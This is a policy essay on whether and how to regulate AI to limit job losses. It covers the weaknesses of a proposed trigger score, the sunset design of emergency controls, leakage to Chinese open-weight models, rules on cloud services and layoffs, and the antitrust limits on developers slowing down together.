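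The calculation has serious problems. Kandasamy's listed values for the United States (*g* = 0.066, *G* = 0.41, *k* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.6) give a minimum of 0.24, but the paper reports about 0.42. Kandasamy also leaves wellbeing out of the derivation because it equals 1 before any automation, but the result depends on how fast wellbeing changes, not on its starting value. Solving the full equation with the same values, and splitting the freed time equally between family and rest, gives about 0.20. The United States falls below all three minimums, but a country with an *r* of 0.30 would fall below only the paper's reported 0.42.

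Nobody measures *r* directly either. Kandasamy suggests estimating it from spending on employment programmes and the reach of collective bargaining, neither of which shows how people spend their free time. The formula for the minimum also does not include job loss, so it would give the same result at 4% unemployment as at 15%.

The score can also treat unemployment as leisure, so regulators shouldn't use it to decide when to restrict an industry. In Kandasamy's own simulations, when governments, companies and workers learned to raise the score under American conditions, they mostly automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week. The score rose well above its target because people had so much free time, even though wages had fallen below a living wage. Kandasamy recommends enforcing the minimum *r* separately to prevent this, and admits that the model doesn't properly cover a collapse in demand.

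### Who would influence the trigger?

If a statistic triggers large government powers, the people who calculate it come under pressure. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A president who wanted to avoid or use controls would have a stronger motive to interfere if a tenth of a point determined whether they took effect. Publishing the formula and the underlying data would at least let outsiders repeat the calculation.

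Large developers could benefit from controls that looked strict. If a trigger froze new releases, the company with the best model on sale at the time would keep its lead until the freeze ended. Big companies can also afford lawyers and economists to argue about exemptions, and they hold much of the data the regulator needs. They have less to bargain over when rules apply automatically than when the regulator grants permission case by case.

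Well-organised occupations would seek favours too. Brookings found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to a union, and under 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. A regulator that listened to whoever lobbied hardest might therefore protect lawyers and truck drivers before call-centre staff. Bills in several states already name professions that AI may not replace. Occupational licensing shows how such protection can persist. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and Anthropic cites evidence that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a matching benefit. A law could limit favouritism by protecting any occupation whose job losses passed a published level, instead of naming occupations.

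### Ending the controls

Temporary powers often last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because every president since had renewed it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Controls on AI should therefore lapse unless Congress votes to keep them.

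Even an expiry date is only a partial safeguard. Congress put one on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The last two lapsed in 2020. A stronger law would let controls run for a year, allow one renewal by a vote of both houses, and require a new law after that. Before the renewal vote, the government's statisticians would have to publish whether exposed workers were still doing worse than others.

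The unemployment rate that ends the controls should also be lower than the rate that starts them. If both were 10%, controls would have started and stopped within a month in 2009. If controls had continued until unemployment fell below 7%, they would have lasted until late 2013, so a time limit is needed as well. Comparing unemployment with earlier years can end measures too early. After the 2007–09 recession, some states were about to lose extended benefits because unemployment had stopped rising, even though it was still very high. Congress had to let them compare it with an earlier year.

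Benefits should continue until the figures improve, so that unemployed people don't lose their income because Congress is deadlocked. A restriction on developers should expire unless Congress renews it, because a mistaken one could hold back the whole economy. Debating renewal would also force Congress to consider whether the job losses were temporary. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short shock, such as those that keep people's income tied to a job, could make matters worse if demand for human work had fallen permanently.

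## Would controls in one country work while rivals keep building?

Controls on American developers alone would probably delay job losses by only a few months, because employers could switch to Chinese models that are nearly as good. Rules on American employers would protect more jobs, because they would apply whichever model a company uses, and they wouldn't hold back military or scientific work.

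### The objection

Suppose the United States stops its developers from selling better models. An insurer that wants to replace its claims handlers waits a few months, then uses a Chinese model that can do the job. The handlers still lose their jobs. The insurer's money goes to a Chinese company, or to nobody if the model is free, so the government has less income to tax and share with the handlers. American developers lose customers, spend less on research and fall behind, and eventually the US armed forces have to use second-best AI.

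When a restricted activity moves to places or suppliers that the restriction doesn't reach, economists call it *leakage*. If leakage were complete, controls would prevent none of the unemployment and would leave the country with less money to deal with it. Someone could accept every other argument for controls and still reject them for this reason.

David Sacks, President Trump's former White House "AI czar", is a prominent advocate of this view. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that Sacks warned overregulation could erase a US lead of only six to nine months. Trump has also warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

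But Sacks doesn't object to every slowdown. In September he said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down but should ask for nothing in return, and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News of fears about AI (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A voluntary slowdown would use up the American lead just as quickly as a compulsory one, so his objection must be partly about who decides.

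### How far behind are the alternatives?

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' parameters private, or "closed". *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and finds when a closed model on public sale first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

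The gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, much shorter than it used to be. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open-weight models didn't catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release.

Other estimates for 2026 are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. By that measure, when the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can complete one of about seven hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

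Some of these figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the test data are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it performs in ordinary work.

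Closed models also have a clear advantage in professional office work. In Mozilla's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. That lead matters to a law firm, but perhaps not to an employer that wants thousands of routine forms processed cheaply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automation tasks, the kind of work that many claims handlers and call-centre staff do.

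Some customers can already switch models easily through OpenRouter, a service that passes their requests to whichever model they choose. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

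Even a permanent freeze on American models would delay automation only by as long as open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is four months, employers would keep using today's best closed model for four months after the freeze, until open-weight models caught up with it. From then on, the best model employers could get would always be the one they would have had four months earlier without the freeze. Four months is about as long as an unemployed American takes to find work in normal times, and much too short for most people to retrain.

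The delay would be longer if open-weight developers depend on having closed models to follow. They can train on a closed model's answers, and knowing what others have already achieved helps them. Nobody knows how much they would slow down without them. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, the gap would close in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for leading models is 3.6 months, so closed models may be pulling ahead again.

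All these comparisons use models that the public can buy, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between public models is the right measure for job loss, because an insurer can only replace workers with models it can buy. Military strength depends more on private models, where the American lead could be longer.

### What the law can still reach

Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights. If Congress banned new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would still be on computers worldwide and would process insurance claims as well as they do today. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

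But an employer needs hardware to run the model as well as the file itself. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, which takes a server full of expensive chips. Mozilla's survey of software developers found that open-weight models reached production (real use in a product or business) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of computing and infrastructure.

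Controls on computing power still have some effect. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has about 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022, and China has about 10%. Limits on chip exports make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models and to serve millions of American customers from China, but they don't stop Chinese models from running in American data centres.

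A rule on the sale of services could cover that case. Most employers would pay a cloud company to run a model this large, and American law applies to cloud companies in the United States whoever built the model. If Congress barred those companies from offering the model for some kinds of work, an insurer that wanted it for that work would have to buy its own servers or send its customers' records abroad. Either is possible, but many companies would be reluctant to do it. The rule would not cover smaller models that run on an ordinary office computer, and those models get better every year.

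Rules on employers are the hardest to avoid by switching AI models. A law that charged the insurer for each claims handler it replaced would cost it the same whether it used Claude, Kimi or its own program. The insurer would also find it difficult to hide that it had replaced 2,000 claims handlers, because they could complain to the regulator.

Employers could also avoid rules on automation by sending work abroad. The insurer could send its claims to a company in Manila that uses AI, and the work would leave the United States without the insurer automating anything. A hospital can't move its nurses' work abroad so easily. Employer rules would therefore protect office jobs less well than jobs that must be done locally, unless the rules also covered outsourcing.

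### Research, sales and layoffs

The competitiveness objection treats slowing research, delaying commercial release and limiting layoffs as if they were the same policy. They would affect jobs and national power quite differently:

| Policy | Military and scientific lead | Sales of American AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow research | Shrinks directly | Fall as rivals' models improve | Delays losses until rivals catch up |
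| Delay commercial release | Safe at first, but developers have less money for research | Fall at home and abroad | Delays losses until rivals catch up |
| Limit or tax layoffs | Little effect | Some lost sales at home, almost none abroad | Protects existing staff whichever model employers use |

A government could keep using advanced models for defence and science while delaying their use in business. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, so limited release is possible. A law could give the armed forces, laboratories and hospitals a new model a year before insurers. But developers pay for research largely with money from business customers and from investors who expect more such customers. After a year or two, the government might have to replace that money or accept a smaller lead over rivals.

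Limits on layoffs avoid most of this problem. Anthropic could continue its research and sell Claude to insurers in Germany, even if American insurers had to pay when they replaced staff with AI.

The cost in lost output depends on what displaced workers would otherwise do. In the earlier insurance example, keeping a claims handler who could have found other work costs society $25,000 a year. For 8 million such workers, the cost would be $200 billion, or about 0.6% of American output. If those workers would have spent the year unemployed, keeping them on would save society $20,000 each, or $160 billion. This is a good reason to slow layoffs only in a crisis, when other jobs are scarce.

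Some employers would also lose business to foreign rivals. Suppose an American software company had to keep 1,000 workers, and replacing each with AI would save $40,000 a year. Its costs would be $40 million a year higher than those of a foreign rival that automated. But exports are only about a ninth of American output. Most employers, including nearly all hospitals, shops and home insurers, compete mainly with companies that would have to follow the same rule.

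### Replies to the China argument

Supporters of controls point out that rivals face the same unemployment. China also has millions of office workers, and its courts have already made some AI layoffs expensive. Its leaders may not want companies to replace people as fast as the technology allows. That is a fair answer to the fear that China will automate its whole economy while America hesitates, but it doesn't stop leakage, because Chinese AI companies such as Moonshot can sell to American insurers even if Beijing protects office workers at home.

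An essay in The American Prospect rejects the AI contest between the US and China as a "race to the bottom where Chinese and American workers both end up victims". It proposes taxing AI companies on tokens and computing power to pay for a large public jobs programme. The government would adjust the rate until AI no longer raised unemployment. The essay describes a slower spread of AI as "a feature as much as a bug". But like Irwin and colleagues' token tax, this tax would miss models that employers run on their own machines, and each rise in the rate would give more employers a reason to switch to those models.

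In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) divides AI competition between countries into five contests: building the most advanced AI, adopting it across the economy, dominating the world market for it, gaining military power from it, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in disaster. Jackson argues that long-term success depends on the benefit left after accidents and disruption, so a country that starts later but manages the damage better could come out ahead.

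Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI. One starts a year earlier but loses $40 billion a year to disruption, while the other loses $20 billion. The early starter nets $60 billion a year and the late starter $80 billion, so the late starter's total net gain catches up four years after its rival began and is larger from then on. If the early start were worth far more than $100 billion, perhaps because it gave a lasting military advantage, the late starter might never catch up.

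Jackson lists job displacement and a possible violent backlash among the harms, but writes mostly about accidents and misuse. The paper also sets aside the question of who gains and loses within a country. Its advice is more about how organisations use AI than how developers build it, so it gives much stronger support for preparing for job loss than for restricting developers.

Senator Sanders's moratorium bill is the only proposal that also tries to slow foreign rivals. According to the U.S. Senate text, it would ban hardware exports to countries without comparable laws on everything the bill lists, even union jobs at data centres. China would be very unlikely to pass such laws, and Britain or Japan might not either.

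The hardware ban could widen the open-weight gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer chips. It would also cost American companies a lot. More than a quarter of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is outside the United States, and American companies designed most of the chips. Foreign buyers would have a strong reason to buy from Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which would weaken the ban year by year.

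When a reporter asked whether the moratorium would help China, Representative Ocasio-Cortez replied that it wasn't about "a denialism of science or American competitiveness", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. She said development could continue once companies paid for their own energy and infrastructure. Her answer covers how the pause would end but not what would happen to the American lead in the meantime.

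### Could rivals slow down together?

An agreed slowdown would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first. The moratorium bill quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause on similar terms. Neither man would have to act until others agreed. Governments tried to reach agreements with each other in 2026, as did companies, but none of these efforts was mainly about jobs.

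Chris Hyams, who used to run the job-search company Indeed, urged the US and China to make AI safety a shared priority in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026). He wrote it before Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September. That summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control".

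The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military AI decisions, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. If the two governments couldn't agree on that in writing, they are far from agreeing to limit what their companies may sell. A treaty on jobs would be even harder to reach, because China sells AI models that displace foreign workers as well as its own and would be giving up export income partly to protect American clerical jobs.

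On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Developers would track their progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the natural logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. At that level, the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

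The measure needs work before companies could use it as a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90 units. If the first divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their errors per token are 0.69 and 0.50, so the second would seem to have passed the limit long before the first. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this particular problem, as long as everyone tested on the same text.

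OpenAI repeated the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it justifies limits as necessary to preserve human control. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI hasn't yet said exactly where the first limit should be.

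In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) connects the proposal to employment, calling job loss the most pressing danger for most families. Common limits might well slow displacement as a side effect, but only by holding back future models. Developers could keep selling everything below the limit, and today's models can already do a lot of office work. Fauchet is right that a few companies can't make such limits work. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped at the same point, Chinese open-weight developers could reach it within months and keep going.

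American developers also face an antitrust obstacle to slowing down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

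The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors' similar behaviour isn't enough without facts suggesting they agreed on it. If several executives say publicly that AI is moving too fast, they may simply all think so. A signed promise not to train models beyond a certain level would be much riskier, because it would limit what competitors offer their customers.

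Good intentions wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement to sell less AI to protect jobs would be even harder to defend, since customers would pay more so that other companies' employees could keep their jobs.

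Companies can legally ask Congress for the same limits, however. Under a doctrine that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby together even for a law that would reduce competition. If Congress set the limit, developers would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another. But the limit would apply only where American law does, so employers could still turn to Chinese models.
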